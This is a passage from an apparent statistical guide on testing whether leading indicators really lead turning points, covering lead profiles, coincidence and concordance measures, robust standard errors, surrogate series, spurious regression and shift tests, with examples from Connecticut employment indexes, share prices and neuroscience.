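This set of results is the lead profile. A lead of exactly zero is the same with either sign, so it doubles the number of combinations that tie with the real data, which partly explains the jump at three months.

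The method assumes that, for an unrelated indicator, leads and lags of any given length are equally common and the sign of one lead is independent of the sign of the next. It does not assume a bell curve, but Banerji and colleagues go further and present it as free of assumptions about the probability distribution of the leads.

### The Connecticut indexes

The Connecticut study compared the old and new leading employment indexes at seven turning points between 1971 and 1992 (four troughs and three peaks). The new index kept four of the old one's five components, replaced the fifth with a slightly broader measure of the working week, and added corporate bond yields.

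| Turn in employment | Old index's lead (months) | New index's lead (months) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1971, trough | 10 | 10 |
| May 1974, peak | 6 | 14 |
| November 1975, trough | 7 | 6 |
| March 1980, peak | 3 | 7 |
| January 1983, trough | 3 | 12 |
| April 1988, peak | 0 | 0 |
| February 1992, trough | 9 | 13 |
| **Median** | **6** | **10** |

Banerji and colleagues use the new index's lead profile to report more than 95 per cent confidence in a lead of up to seven months and more than 90 per cent in a lead of up to nine. They define confidence as 100 per cent minus the p-value. But applying their method to the leads in the table gives slightly shorter limits.

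| Lead of at least | p-value, old index | p-value, new index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 3 months | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| 4 months | 0.094 | 0.023 |
| 5 months | 0.19 | 0.031 |
| 6 months | 0.42 | 0.047 |
| 7 months | above 0.5 | 0.094 |
| 8 months | above 0.5 | 0.20 |

On this count, the new index reaches 95 per cent confidence only for leads of up to six months, and 90 per cent for leads of up to seven. The old index reaches those levels for leads of up to three and four months. The new index still looks better, but how much better is uncertain. A direct test of the seven differences between the two indexes gives a p-value of 0.06 for any improvement. The new index's p-values are also too low, because its designers already knew about these turns.

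The results were much weaker for the growth-rate cycle. Confidence that the new index led turning points reached 95 per cent only for a lead of one month, and confidence that it led by more than the old index never passed 57 per cent.

The lead profile does not account for false alarms. The old index had an extra trough in June 1980 and an extra peak in July 1981 that matched no turn in employment, and neither affects the test result. False alarms also matter when choosing components. Housing permits and bond yields had the longest median leads, 14 months each, but each also had four extra turns. A component that turns often has more chances to turn at the right time, so an analyst should read a lead profile together with the trigger rate.

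The researchers also tested both sets of indexes in a forecasting model. It predicted each of four series (the current and leading indexes, nonfarm employment and the unemployment rate) from the past 12 months of all four, with a statistical penalty that pulled most coefficients towards zero. The researchers forecast one to six months ahead, added a month of data, re-estimated the model and forecast again. The table shows the typical error for nonfarm employment as a fraction of the error from assuming no change, so a figure below 1 means the model was more accurate.

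| Period | Old indexes | New indexes |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–87 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 1988–90 | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| 1991–93 | 1.33 | 0.91 |
| 1994–96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1997–99 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1998–2000 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The old indexes forecast better in the 1980s and the new ones better in the late 1990s. Banerji and colleagues point to changes in the state's economy, including defence cuts after the Cold War, job losses in finance and the opening of a large casino. They had built the new indexes with data that covered these changes. The table also makes the model look more accurate than it is, because it shows the best of five versions, and the researchers used these same forecasts to identify the best one. The results for the unemployment rate were worse.

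### How matching can create a lead

The lead profile starts from a list of leads, so we must first decide which indicator turn goes with which target turn. A natural rule, matching each target turn with the most recent indicator turn before it, makes every lead positive even if the two series are unrelated.

Suppose an indicator reaches a trough every 20 months, in months 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 110. The target has troughs in months 17, 42, 76, 89 and 103, for unrelated reasons.

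| Target trough | Lead from the last indicator trough before it | Lead from the nearest indicator trough on either side |
|---|---|---|
| Month 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Month 42 | 12 | −8 |
| Month 76 | 6 | 6 |
| Month 89 | 19 | −1 |
| Month 103 | 13 | −7 |

With the backward rule, all five leads are positive and the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. The clockwork indicator even passes the test for a lead of at least six months, because every lead stays positive after the analyst subtracts five months. If the analyst instead uses the nearest trough on either side, the leads add up to −3 months and the p-value is 0.69.

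The backward rule invalidates the test because it makes a negative lead impossible, while the null hypothesis gives each lead an even chance of being negative. More data would not help, since even an unrelated indicator would get a p-value of 1 in 1,024 with ten target turns.

Matching with the nearest turn on either side fixes this but creates a different error. If an indicator turns every 20 months and leads by 12, the nearest indicator turn is the next one, eight months after the target turns. The analyst would record a lag of eight months instead of a lead of 12.

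A safer approach is to choose any sensible rule in advance and apply the same rule to simulated indicators that have no link to the target. If these unrelated indicators also show an average lead of 11 months, that lead is no evidence that the real indicator turns first. Event coincidence analysis already makes this kind of comparison. It also looks only backwards from each target turn, but its formula gives the chance that a random indicator turn would fall in the same period.

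The tables by Banerji and colleagues include lags, so their matching rule did not look only backward. For instance, they matched the April 1988 employment peak with a peak in the average working week 12 months later. But they still had to decide which turns to match and which to label as extra. They matched the March 1980 peak with a turn in bond yields 30 months earlier, a gap that most coincidence windows would exclude.

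### Different leads at peaks and troughs

These tests usually pool peaks and troughs to get a larger sample, which makes sense only if the indicator leads both by a similar amount. *Do Leading Indicators Lead Peaks More Than Troughs?* (Paap, Segers and van Dijk, 2007) examined whether this holds for the Conference Board's leading index. By the Conference Board's own record, the index had led downturns since the Second World War by 8 to 20 months, and upturns by only 1 to 10.

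"Do Leading Indicators Lead Peaks More Than Troughs?" fits a regime-switching model to the leading index and US industrial production from 1959 to 2004. In the model, both series go through the same expansions and recessions, but the index can enter and leave a recession some months before production does, and the two leads can differ. Both leads are estimated from the data, so nobody has to match turns by hand.

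The index led production by an average of 7.3 months at peaks and 3.5 months at troughs, with an estimated 5 per cent probability that the two leads were equal. These figures come from a version of the model that allows for the fall in US economic volatility around 1984. In that version, the data favoured unequal leads over equal ones by a factor of about nine. Without the allowance, the factor was about 2,200, even though the leads were closer together, at 6.3 and 4.0 months. The strength of the evidence for unequal leads therefore depended heavily on how the model treated volatility.

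The later journal version, Paap's *Do leading indicators lead peaks more than troughs?* (2009), used a broader target, the Conference Board's index of current economic activity. The leading index led that target by nearly a year at peaks but by only one quarter at troughs. The lead at peaks may be longer than in the earlier version because industrial production tended to turn down early in the post-war decades, which would shorten any lead over it.

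Leads may also vary with the severity of the recession. Cakmakli, Paap and van Dijk (2011), in *Measuring and Predicting Heterogeneous Recessions*, found that a leading index led industrial production by 6.5 months in severe recessions and by a year in mild ones. If that pattern is general, people get less warning of severe downturns, for which they most need time to prepare.

Both kinds of test work poorly when leads differ between peaks and troughs. With leads of about 11 months at peaks and three at troughs, a six-month window would miss most of the peaks, and a 12-month window would make chance hits at troughs much more common. In a lead profile, the median of the pooled leads might describe neither peaks nor troughs. An analyst can avoid these problems by testing peaks and troughs separately, with a window suited to each.

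She shouldn't assume that the lead will be longer at peaks, however. In Connecticut the new index led the four troughs by a median of 11 months and the three peaks by a median of seven. Over the growth-rate cycle it led all eight troughs, by a median of 4.5 months, but the seven peaks by a median of only one. There are too few turning points in employment to tell whether Connecticut differs from the country as a whole. Three peaks allow only eight combinations of signs and four troughs only 16, so separate lead profiles could not give a p-value below 0.125 for the peaks or 0.0625 for the troughs, however long the leads were.

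## When turning points are not independent

The coincidence formula assumes that turning points occur independently. A dating rule breaks this assumption by making peaks and troughs alternate and keeping them a minimum distance apart, whatever the data. The process behind the series can also break it by producing events in bursts, as when one earthquake triggers others. Spacing and bursts change the odds of an accidental match differently.

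### How spacing and bursts change the odds

The earlier example has a record of 120 months with six target turns, eight indicator turns and a six-month window. A target turn is a hit if it falls in the six months after an indicator turn, so the probability of a hit by chance is the share of the 120 months that fall in at least one of these windows.

If the eight indicator turns fall at random, their six-month shaded stretches cover 34 per cent of the calendar on average, because some overlap. If a dating rule keeps the turns at least six months apart, the stretches do not overlap, and they cover 48 months, or 40 per cent. If the turns come in four separate pairs, with a month between the two turns in each pair, each pair shades seven months, which makes 28 months in total, or 23 per cent.

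When target events come in bursts, the shaded share stays the same but hits cluster. If six target events come in two bursts of three, each within a single month, one well-placed indicator turn produces three hits.

| Arrangement | Chance of a lucky hit at each target event | Chance of at least five hits out of six |
|---|---|---|
| All turns fall independently | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Indicator turns at least six months apart | 0.40 | 0.04 |
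| Indicator turns in four pairs | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| Target events in two bursts of three | 0.34 | 0.11 |

The formula gives a p-value of 0.02 for five hits in all four cases. That value is too small if the indicator's turns are well spaced or the target's events come in bursts, and too large if only the indicator's turns cluster.

The problem is worse when both series turn at regular intervals. Suppose both turn every 20 months for unrelated reasons. If one target turn happens to fall within six months after an indicator turn, they all do. The chance of a perfect record over six target turns is therefore 6 in 20, or 30 per cent. If the six turns were independent, each with a 30 per cent chance of a hit, the chance of a perfect record would be less than one in a thousand.

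Strict dating rules make turning points less independent. The Bry-Boschan program requires at least 15 months between peaks, so at most eight peaks fit into 120 months. An indicator with eight peaks would have them at almost regular intervals.

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they test whether two nerve cells fire together more often than they would by chance. Shahi, van Vreeswijk and Pipa (2016), in *Serial Spike Time Correlations Affect Probability Distribution of Joint Spike Events*, describe the spacing of events by the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. It equals 1 for a Poisson process and is usually lower for regular events and higher for bursts. An analyst can compute it for each list of turning points before trusting the formula. However, eight turning points have only seven gaps, which are enough to reveal nearly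 regular spacing but not much else.

### Comparing phases instead of dates

Another approach is to compare the phases of the two series month by month. This uses the whole record, and nobody has to decide which turns match. The *concordance index* is the share of time that two series spend in the same phase:

I = (months when both expand + months when both contract) / T.

McDermott and Scott (2000), in *Concordance in Business Cycles*, studied how well a test based on this index performs. They applied the test to output in several major industrial countries and found limited evidence of widespread concordance.

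Two unrelated series can have a high index. If each expands 90 per cent of the time, both expand in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of months and both contract in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so they agree 82 per cent of the time. The lowest possible index for two such series is 80 per cent, which occurs when their contractions never overlap. Pagan uses the 82 per cent example to warn against reading the index as evidence of a link, though he adds that a policymaker may only care how often two economies are in the same phase, and not why.

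The *phase correlation* corrects for the agreement that long expansions produce by themselves. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of time the two series spend expanding, and b is the share of time they both expand, then

r = (b − m₁m₂) / √[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)].

For the two unrelated series, b is 0.81 and r is zero. If the index rose from 82 to 90 per cent, b would be 0.85 and r would be 0.04/0.09, or 0.44.

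Pagan applied both measures to monthly share prices from 1875 to 1997, treating rising markets as expansions and falling markets as contractions. Prices were in a rising phase 56 per cent of the time in the UK and 61 per cent in the US. Two unrelated markets with those percentages would be in the same phase 51 per cent of the time. The UK and US markets were in the same phase 66 per cent of the time, and their phase correlation was 0.29. Australia and the US agreed 61 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent by chance, and their phase correlation was 0.16.

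The phases can also come from a model instead of a turning-point rule. In *How well do Markov switching models describe actual business cycles?*, Smith and Summers took them from regime-switching models of several countries' GDP.

### Why the ordinary standard error is too small

To judge whether a correlation could be luck, analysts usually divide it by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples. A value of this *t-ratio* above about 2 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The ordinary standard error formula assumes that each month is an independent observation. But if two markets both happen to be rising in March, they will probably both be rising in April, so the ordinary method counts the same coincidence again every month until one market turns.

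For the US stock market, Pagan found a correlation of 0.89 between one month's phase and the next. Some of this persistence comes from the dating rule. He shows this by assuming that growth is independent from quarter to quarter and negative 21 per cent of the time, a figure based on US GDP. Under the calculus rule, the phases are then also independent. But under a rule that ends a phase only after two quarters of growth in the opposite direction, the correlation between one quarter's phase and the next is 0.62. For the NBER's phases over the same years it was 0.67, so a dating rule alone could produce nearly all of the persistence in US business cycles.

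Persistence in growth itself has a smaller effect. Pagan estimates a correlation of 0.34 between one quarter's US growth and the next. In a trendless series with that correlation and normally distributed growth, the phases assigned by the calculus rule would have a correlation of only 0.22 from one quarter to the next.

In *Synchronization of cycles*, Harding and Pagan (2004) proposed tests that allow for persistence by using a *robust standard error*. A common way to calculate one is as follows.

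1. Subtract the average from each series of ones and zeros, and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply the two results month by month. The average of these products is the phase correlation.
3. Compute the variance of the products, c₀, and their covariance with the products one month later, two months later and so on up to L months, c₁, c₂, …, c_L.
4. Add them up as v = c₀ + 2(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_Lc_L), where the weights w fall steadily towards zero as the gap grows.
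5. The standard error is √(v/T).

The ordinary calculation uses only c₀ from step 4. If agreement in one month makes agreement in the next more likely, the other terms are positive, and including them increases the standard error. Pagan's t-ratios fell sharply when he allowed for persistence.

| Share prices | Phase correlation | Ordinary t-ratio | Robust t-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US, 1875–1997 | 0.29 | 18.8 | 3.9 |
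| Australia and US, 1875–1997 | 0.16 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Australia and UK, 1875–1997 | 0.39 | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| UK and US, 1945–1997 | 0.28 | 12.3 | 2.4 |

The evidence of a link between the Australian and US markets goes from apparently overwhelming to borderline. However, the ordinary t-ratios look too high. Over 1,469 months, the textbook formula gives about 12 instead of 18.8 for a correlation of 0.29, and about 6 instead of 10.2 for a correlation of 0.16.

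The robust t-ratios are easier to reproduce. Suppose two series are unrelated, and the phase of each is correlated with its own value a month earlier, by a in one series and b in the other. If these correlations fade at a constant rate over longer gaps, persistence multiplies the variance of the estimated correlation between the two phases by about (1 + ab)/(1 − ab). With 0.89 for both series, the factor is 8.6. The standard error is then 2.9 times as large, which reduces the textbook t-ratios to about 4 and 2, very close to Pagan's. It also means that 122 years of monthly data provide only about as much information about the correlation as 170 independent months.

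The robust method keeps all the data and needs no model of how the series turn, but it estimates persistence from the record and relies on large-sample theory. The record should therefore contain many phases, which matters more than having many months, and L should be at least as long as a typical phase. Ten years of monthly data with two or three contractions would give a very uncertain standard error.

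### Shifting one series to look for a lead

The concordance index compares the same month in both series, so a high value doesn't show that either one leads. It can also hide a lead. Suppose a target repeatedly expands for 30 months and contracts for 10, and an indicator does the same six months earlier. The two disagree for six months around each peak and six around each trough, or 12 months in every 40. Their index is 70 per cent, against 62.5 per cent for unrelated series with the same phase lengths, and their phase correlation is only 0.2.

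To test for a six-month lead, the analyst compares the indicator's phase in each month with the target's phase six months later. In the example, the index rises to 100 per cent. The comparison loses six months of data because the first six target months have no earlier indicator month to match.

As with the coincidence window, she should choose the shift in advance. If she tries every shift from 0 to 24 months and reports the best, she has to compare it with the best of the same 25 shifts for unrelated series. When cycles are regular, more than one shift can fit. In the example, moving the indicator 34 months the other way also gives perfect agreement, so she can't tell a six-month lead from a 34-month lag using the phases alone. A single shift also can't fit an indicator that leads peaks by much longer than it leads troughs.

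Pagan compared the phases of US share prices and the business cycle in the same month. Over the whole record, their correlation was 0.27, and the t-ratio fell from 11.7 to 5.0 when made robust. After the Second World War, the correlation was about half its pre-war value of 0.31, and the robust t-ratio was 2.1. These figures are decent evidence of a link, but they don't show which series turned first. If share prices led by several months, the same-month correlation would understate the link.

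A quarterly window rule with k = 2 uses data from the next two quarters to decide the current phase, so a forecasting regression that explains current data with the current phase is partly using future data. Pagan recommends using the phase from three quarters earlier.

### Shuffling the gaps between turns

An analyst who prefers to count matched dates can keep the counts from event coincidence analysis and replace the Poisson null hypothesis with a more realistic one. If she has only the dates, she can build that null by shuffling the gaps between them.

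1. List the gaps between successive indicator turns.
2. Put the gaps in a random order and rebuild the dates from them.
3. Slide all the dates by a random number of months, and move any that run past the end of the record round to the beginning.
4. Count the hits against the real target turns.
5. Repeat many times to get the p-value, as in the Poisson simulation.

Step 3 matters because reordering the gaps leaves the first and last turns where they were. If an indicator turns exactly every 20 months, reordering the gaps doesn't move any of its turns. If the list contains both peaks and troughs, the analyst should shuffle the lengths of expansions and contractions separately so that short contractions don't become short expansions.

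Shuffling preserves the number of turns and the lengths of the gaps between them, except at the join created in step 3, so the shuffled series still meets any minimum spacing in the dating rule. It removes the link with the target, as intended, but it also changes the order of the gaps. This matters if short gaps tend to follow short gaps, because the real series then has long bursts of turns that shuffling breaks up.

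Shahi and colleagues tested the effect of gap order by simulating nerve cells that fired independently of one another. They compared cells whose successive gaps were independent with cells whose gaps had the same distribution but each depended on the last. Some types of dependence widened the spread of accidental coincidences, and others narrowed it. An analyst who assumes too narrow a spread will get more false positives. They conclude that small differences in how a series is arranged can greatly change the result, and that tests which rearrange the events look inadequate.

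That conclusion may be too pessimistic for well-spaced turning points, but the method does need many events. Donges and colleagues recommend it only "given a large number of events". For floods and epidemics, they had too few events to estimate the gaps well, so they kept the Poisson null hypothesis. With eight turns, the seven gaps can be arranged in 5,040 orders, but every artificial series reuses the same seven gaps, which may be a poor sample of those the process could produce.

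### Surrogate series that pass through the same rule

If the analyst has the full monthly series behind the turning points, she can create surrogate series and date their turning points the same way she dated the real ones. The simplest surrogate is a random reordering of the monthly values. As *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) explains, this tests the hypothesis that the values are independent, which is rarely what an analyst of turning points wants to test. In a series of independent values, each month has a one in 11 chance of being the highest in the 11-month window centred on it. The window rule with k = 5 would therefore find about ten peaks in 120 months, even if the real series had three.

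A better surrogate keeps the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between the series and its own earlier values. Donges and colleagues suggest a standard method, the iterative amplitude adjusted Fourier transform (IAAFT). It relies on the fact that any series can be written as a sum of regular waves of different lengths, whose heights determine the series' autocorrelation.

1. Shuffle the indicator's values into a random order.
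2. Change the height of each wave in the shuffled series to match the real series. This restores the autocorrelation but alters the values.
3. Replace the highest value with the highest real value, the second highest with the second highest real value, and so on. This restores the values but slightly disturbs the waves.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until little changes.
5. Put the surrogate through the same smoothing, dating rule and minimum phase lengths as the real indicator.
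6. Count its hits against the real target, and repeat the whole process for several hundred surrogates.

If B is the number of surrogates and m is the number that do at least as well as the real indicator, the p-value is (m + 1)/(B + 1). With 499 surrogates, nine of which do at least as well, the p-value is 10/500, or 0.02.

Step 5 reproduces the alternation and spacing that the dating rule imposes, and leaving it out can change the result. In *Where should the null live?*, Herrera-Marín (2026) tested whether weeks with many days above a pollution limit cluster together more than expected at 31 monitoring stations in Chile. The clustering was significant at all 31 stations when tested against surrogates of the weekly series, but at only two when tested against surrogates of the daily readings that were put through the same limit and weekly count. A separate model of daily pollution, with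 seasons and a memory of at most two weeks, agreed with the daily surrogates at 30 of the 31 stations.

The comparison changed two things at once, because the daily surrogates also kept each reading in its original calendar month. Pollution in Chile peaks in winter, and the weekly surrogates tended to scatter the worst weeks. When Herrera-Marín varied the limit by month to even out the seasons, the number of stations where only the weekly test was significant fell from 29 to five, so seasonality explains most of the gap. In simulations without extra clustering, randomising the derived counts gave false positives 12.6 per cent of the time and randomising the original series 4.7 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent expected from a correct test. These tests looked for clustering within one series, but anyone testing for a lead has to make the same choice about what to randomise.

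IAAFT surrogates keep the exact values of a series and approximately keep its autocorrelation, but they lose any asymmetry between rises and falls. If an indicator climbs slowly and collapses suddenly, its surrogates will rise and fall at about the same speed on average. For a series with a trend, the analyst can make surrogates of the monthly growth rates and add them back up before dating the turns.

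The method uses every monthly value, so it can work with fewer turning points than interval shuffling needs. But the record has to cover several cycles. If it covers only one or two, the longest waves dominate, and the data contain little evidence about how such waves usually behave.

### Event synchronization and clustered events

*Event synchronization* is another way to count matches, originally developed for recordings of brain activity. Its coincidence window adapts to the spacing of the events instead of being fixed. For each pair of events, one from each series, the window is half the shortest of the four gaps between these events and the ones immediately before and after them in their own series.

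Suppose an indicator turns in months 35, 50 and 62, and a target turns in months 30, 54 and 75. For the middle pair, the gaps to the neighbouring turns in each series are 15 and 12 months for the indicator and 24 and 21 months for the target. The window is half the shortest gap, or six months, so the turns in months 50 and 54 match. If the indicator also turns in month 51, the shortest gap is one month and the window shrinks to half a month. The indicator's turns in months 50 and 51 then both fail to match the target's turn in month 54, although the evidence of a link is no weaker. A fixed six-month window would still count a match.

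Odenweller and Donner (2020), in *Disentangling synchrony from serial dependency in paired event time series*, measured this effect in simulations. They generated pairs of series in which each value depended on the last:

x_t = φx_{t−1} + κ₁y_{t−1} + noise
y_t = φy_{t−1} + κ₂x_{t−1} + noise.

A larger φ makes each series more persistent, so its extreme values cluster. κ₁ and κ₂ set how strongly each series influences the other. Each series had 1,000 values, and the highest 100 counted as events. Odenweller and Donner ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and used a fixed window of three time steps for coincidence analysis.

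When each series influenced the other with a strength of 0.2, the event synchronization score at first fell as φ rose, although the link between the series had not changed. The coincidence rate rose throughout. When only one series influenced the other, the synchronization score fell until φ reached about 0.7, while the coincidence rate rose slowly for almost all strengths of influence. Above 0.7, the synchronization score rose and the coincidence rate fell. Odenweller and Donner suggest that coincidences became rarer because each series' events had clustered in a few parts of the record, and the clusters often did not overlap.

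Coincidence analysis was less affected because clustering can't shrink a fixed window. But its score still rose with clustering while the influence between the series stayed the same. A higher coincidence rate therefore doesn't show that one indicator is better than another if its events also cluster more. Odenweller and Donner compared average scores, but not how often each method would wrongly report a significant link between unrelated series. Their results favour a fixed window, but they don't justify using the Poisson formula with clustered events.

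The problem also appeared in real data. Odenweller and Donner examined heavy rainfall at 22,400 points across the Indian monsoon region from 1998 to 2015 and calculated how often one day of heavy rain directly followed another at each point. Event synchronization tended to find more links for places where heavy rain came on isolated days, including some that earlier studies had considered central to the monsoon. This relationship between isolated days and the number of links was much weaker with coincidence analysis.

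The two methods gave similar results on five pairs of rat brain recordings, most of them with regular epileptic spikes. They should also mostly agree when a dating rule keeps peaks well apart. A fixed window is safer for events that may come in bursts, such as AI incidents, and it lets the analyst test for a specific lead, such as six months.

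## When the series are not stationary

The tests described so far can allow for turning points that come in bursts or at regular intervals, but they assume that the average rate of turning points and the length of the lead stay constant. That is doubtful in a field that changes quickly. Two unrelated series can look linked if both have a trend in their level, or if the rate of turning points changes in both. A lead that changes over time tends to hide a real link.

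### Trends in level

A *random walk* is a series that moves up or down by a random amount each period, regardless of its earlier moves. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated unrelated random walks of 50 values each and regressed one on another. A standard test at the 5 per cent level found a relationship in 76 of 100 cases. When they used five unrelated random walks to explain a sixth, the test found a relationship in 96 of 100, and the regression accounted for 59 per cent of the variance on average.

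Such a result is a *spurious regression*. A random walk tends to drift a long way in one direction, and any two drifting series will line up fairly well, either directly or inversely. The robust standard errors in the previous section correct for persistence, but they break down as persistence approaches its maximum. If two unrelated series have 20 observations each, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous value, the variance formula in that section gives the correlation between them a variance of 0.48. One series therefore "explains" nearly half the variance of the other on average. For a random walk, the correlation with the previous value is effectively 1, and the formula gives no finite answer.

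A longer record makes the problem worse. Giles (2015), in *illustrating spurious regressions*, recounts a proof by the econometrician Peter Phillips that the t-ratio in a spurious regression grows with the sample size, so an analyst with enough data will almost always find a "significant" link.

Shifting one series to look for a lead does not help either. *The Tech Decoupling* (Baloda, 2023) compared daily indices of technology shares and other shares in the Nasdaq-100 from 2006 to 2023. The correlation between them faded very slowly as the gap between the dates grew to 1,000 trading days, or about four years. Both indices rose more than fourfold over the period, which is enough to produce this pattern even if neither index leads the other.

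### What differencing repairs and destroys

The usual remedy is *differencing*, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one. When Granger and Newbold did this to their random walks, the test found a false relationship between two series in 8 of 100 cases instead of 76. They also cite a regression of UK consumption on two other economic series for 1947–62, which explained 99 per cent of the variance in levels but none of the variance in changes.

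Differencing doesn't always bring the error rate down to 5 per cent. When Granger and Newbold added independent noise to each random walk and then took differences, the test still gave false positives about twice as often as it should. Very persistent growth can raise the error rate further. In simulations from *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity*, unrelated non-stationary series gave false positives 27 to 97 per cent of the time. Testing their changes instead reduced this to at most 1.8 per cent over most of the range of persistence, but the rate was still about 21 per cent at the most persistent setting.

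One drawback of differencing is that it makes measurement errors more prominent, because each change contains the errors of two values. If an index rises by one point a month and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the error in the monthly change has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which is larger than the true change.

Differencing also discards information about levels. Two trending series are *cointegrated* if some combination of them is stationary, so they cannot drift apart permanently. If a target has fallen behind such an indicator, it will probably catch up, but a test that uses only the latest changes can't detect the gap. Baloda tested the two share indices for cointegration and found no evidence of it (a statistic of 3.6, against a threshold of 15.7 at the 10 per cent level), despite their high correlation. Granger and Newbold suggest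 building models with both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

*Detrending* subtracts a fitted trend instead. This works if the series fluctuates around a fixed line, but subtracting a line from a random walk leaves it non-stationary. Detrending can also move the turning points, as the section on dating showed.

Tests based on the dates of turning points are less vulnerable to trends than regressions are. The window rule only compares values a few months apart, so it depends on recent changes, not on how far the series has drifted. If the statistical behaviour of those changes stays the same, turning points will keep occurring at the same average rate, even in a random walk.

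A trend can, however, change how often a series turns. Suppose a monthly count of events follows a Poisson distribution whose average starts at 4 and grows by 10 per cent a month, reaching about 1,200 after five years. At the start, random variation is much larger than the growth, and the count falls in more than a third of months. By the end, the variation is small compared with the growth, and the count falls in fewer than one month in 100. Turning points therefore almost disappear, even though the growth rate stays the same.

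### A changing rate of turning points

The earlier coincidence example had 120 months, six target turns, eight indicator turns and a six-month window. It gave an average of 2.0 hits by chance and a p-value of 0.019 for five hits out of six. It assumed a turn was equally likely in any month.

Now suppose that both series turn more often in the second half of the record, for unrelated reasons. The indicator turns once in the first 60 months and seven times in the last 60. The target turns once in the first half and five times in the second. The turns fall at random within each half.

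| Months | Indicator turns | Target turns | Chance of a lucky hit at each target turn | Average lucky hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 61–120 | 7 | 5 | 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52 | 2.6 |
| Whole record | 8 | 6 | | 2.7 |

At least five hits can occur by chance in two ways. Either all five late target turns are hits, with probability 0.039, or exactly four of them and the early one are, with probability 0.177 × 0.10 = 0.018. The total is 0.056, about three times the original p-value. These figures ignore the edges of each half and treat hits as independent. An analyst who used the original formula would report a significant lead at the 5 per cent level, even though the two series share only a busier second half.

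The extra hits arise because the number of pairs in which an indicator turn falls within six months before a target turn depends on the product of the two rates. With constant rates, the average number of such pairs is 8 × 6 × 6/120 = 2.4. With the bunched turns, it is (1 × 1 + 7 × 5) × 6/60 = 3.6, or 50 per cent more. Hits rise less, from 2.0 to 2.7, because several indicator turns before the same target turn count as one hit.

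If the rates move in opposite directions, the error reverses. With seven indicator turns in the first half and one in the second, and the target unchanged, the average number of lucky hits falls to 1.0. The formula would then overestimate lucky hits, and the test could miss a real link.

Such changes are hard to detect when there are few turning points. If both series turned at constant rates, the indicator's eight turns would still split at least as unevenly as seven to one about 7 per cent of the time, and the target's six turns at least as unevenly as five to one 22 per cent of the time. Neither series would therefore fail a test for a constant rate at the 5 per cent level, even though the changes in the two series together triple the p-value. The analyst therefore also has to consider what she knows about the data, such as the growth in reports of AI incidents.

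### Why one steady series is enough

The false link appears only if both rates change. Suppose the target still turns once in the first half and five times in the second, but the indicator is equally likely to turn in any month. Each target turn then has the same 34 per cent chance of a lucky hit whether it falls early or late, so the average is still 2.0 hits.

If instead the indicator is bunched and the target is steady, each target turn is equally likely to fall in the half with a 10 per cent chance of a hit or the half with a 52 per cent chance. The average chance is 31 per cent, slightly lower than before because the windows after the bunched indicator turns overlap more. Five hits out of six would have a p-value of about 0.013, so the original figure of 0.019 is conservative.

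Gütig, Aertsen and Rotter (2001), in *Statistical Significance of Coincident Spikes*, proved a similar result for a test of whether two nerve cells fire together. The test divides a recording into short time bins and counts those in which both cells fired. The original version estimated each cell's firing rate and assumed that both rates were constant. The revised version uses the actual number of bins in which each cell fired, and requires a constant rate in only one cell, which can be either of the two.

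The same reasoning works for turning points. Suppose the six-month windows after the eight indicator turns cover 37 of the 120 months. If the target turns at a constant rate, with at most one turn per month, its six turns are equally likely to fall in any set of six months. Of the roughly 3.65 billion possible sets, 38.5 million have at least five months inside the windows, so the p-value is 0.011. This value does not depend on how the 37 months are spread over the record.

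This calculation still assumes that the target's turns are independent, which is false when the dating rule requires a minimum spacing between turns. Gütig and colleagues make the same assumption and call it a severe restriction.

### Sliding the steady series

A shift test avoids that assumption. Harris (*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, 2020) and Yuan and Shou (*A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, 2024) independently devised the same test. If the indicator is the stationary series, the test works as follows.

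1. Choose a measure of how well the two series match, such as the phase correlation, and shift the indicator by the lead being tested.
2. Cut N months off each end of the target, which leaves room to slide the indicator.
3. Slide the indicator by every number of months from −N to N, and measure the match each time.
4. Count the positions that match at least as well as the unshifted one, including the unshifted one itself. Call this number m.
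5. Use m/(N + 1) as the p-value.

Neighbouring positions use nearly the same data, and Yuan and Shou show that dividing by the number of positions, 2N + 1, can give up to twice as many false positives as intended.

The case of N = 19 shows why N + 1 is safe. Among any 20 consecutive positions, at most one can match better than every other position within 19 months of it. If the indicator is stationary and unrelated to the target, every position has the same chance of doing so, and for the unshifted position that chance is at most 1 in 20. The target can trend or change its rate, because only the indicator is shifted.

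Harris tested the method with N = 19 on pairs of two-state series, which resemble phases, each 300 time steps long. It detected a false link in 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs and a true link in 869 of 1,000 related ones. An ordinary test for a two-by-two table found a link in most of the unrelated pairs. Yuan and Shou found that the method also controlled false positives in two non-stationary examples, a random walk and a series with a rising trend, but their proof does not cover such cases.

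The test needs a long record, however. With N = 19, it uses only 82 of the 120 months, and the p-value cannot be below 0.05. Hit counts can raise this minimum, because they often stay the same when the indicator moves by a month or two. If every shift of up to two months gives the same number of hits, m is at least 5 and the p-value is at least 0.25. To reach 0.05 with m = 5, the analyst would need N = 99, which would remove 198 months of data.

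### When both rates change

If neither series is stationary, the analyst can simulate one of them with a rate of turns that changes over time and compare the simulated turns with the real turns of the other. In the example, each simulation would keep the target's turns fixed and draw one indicator turn from the first half and seven from the second. She has to get the rate right only for the series she simulates, so she should choose the one she understands better.

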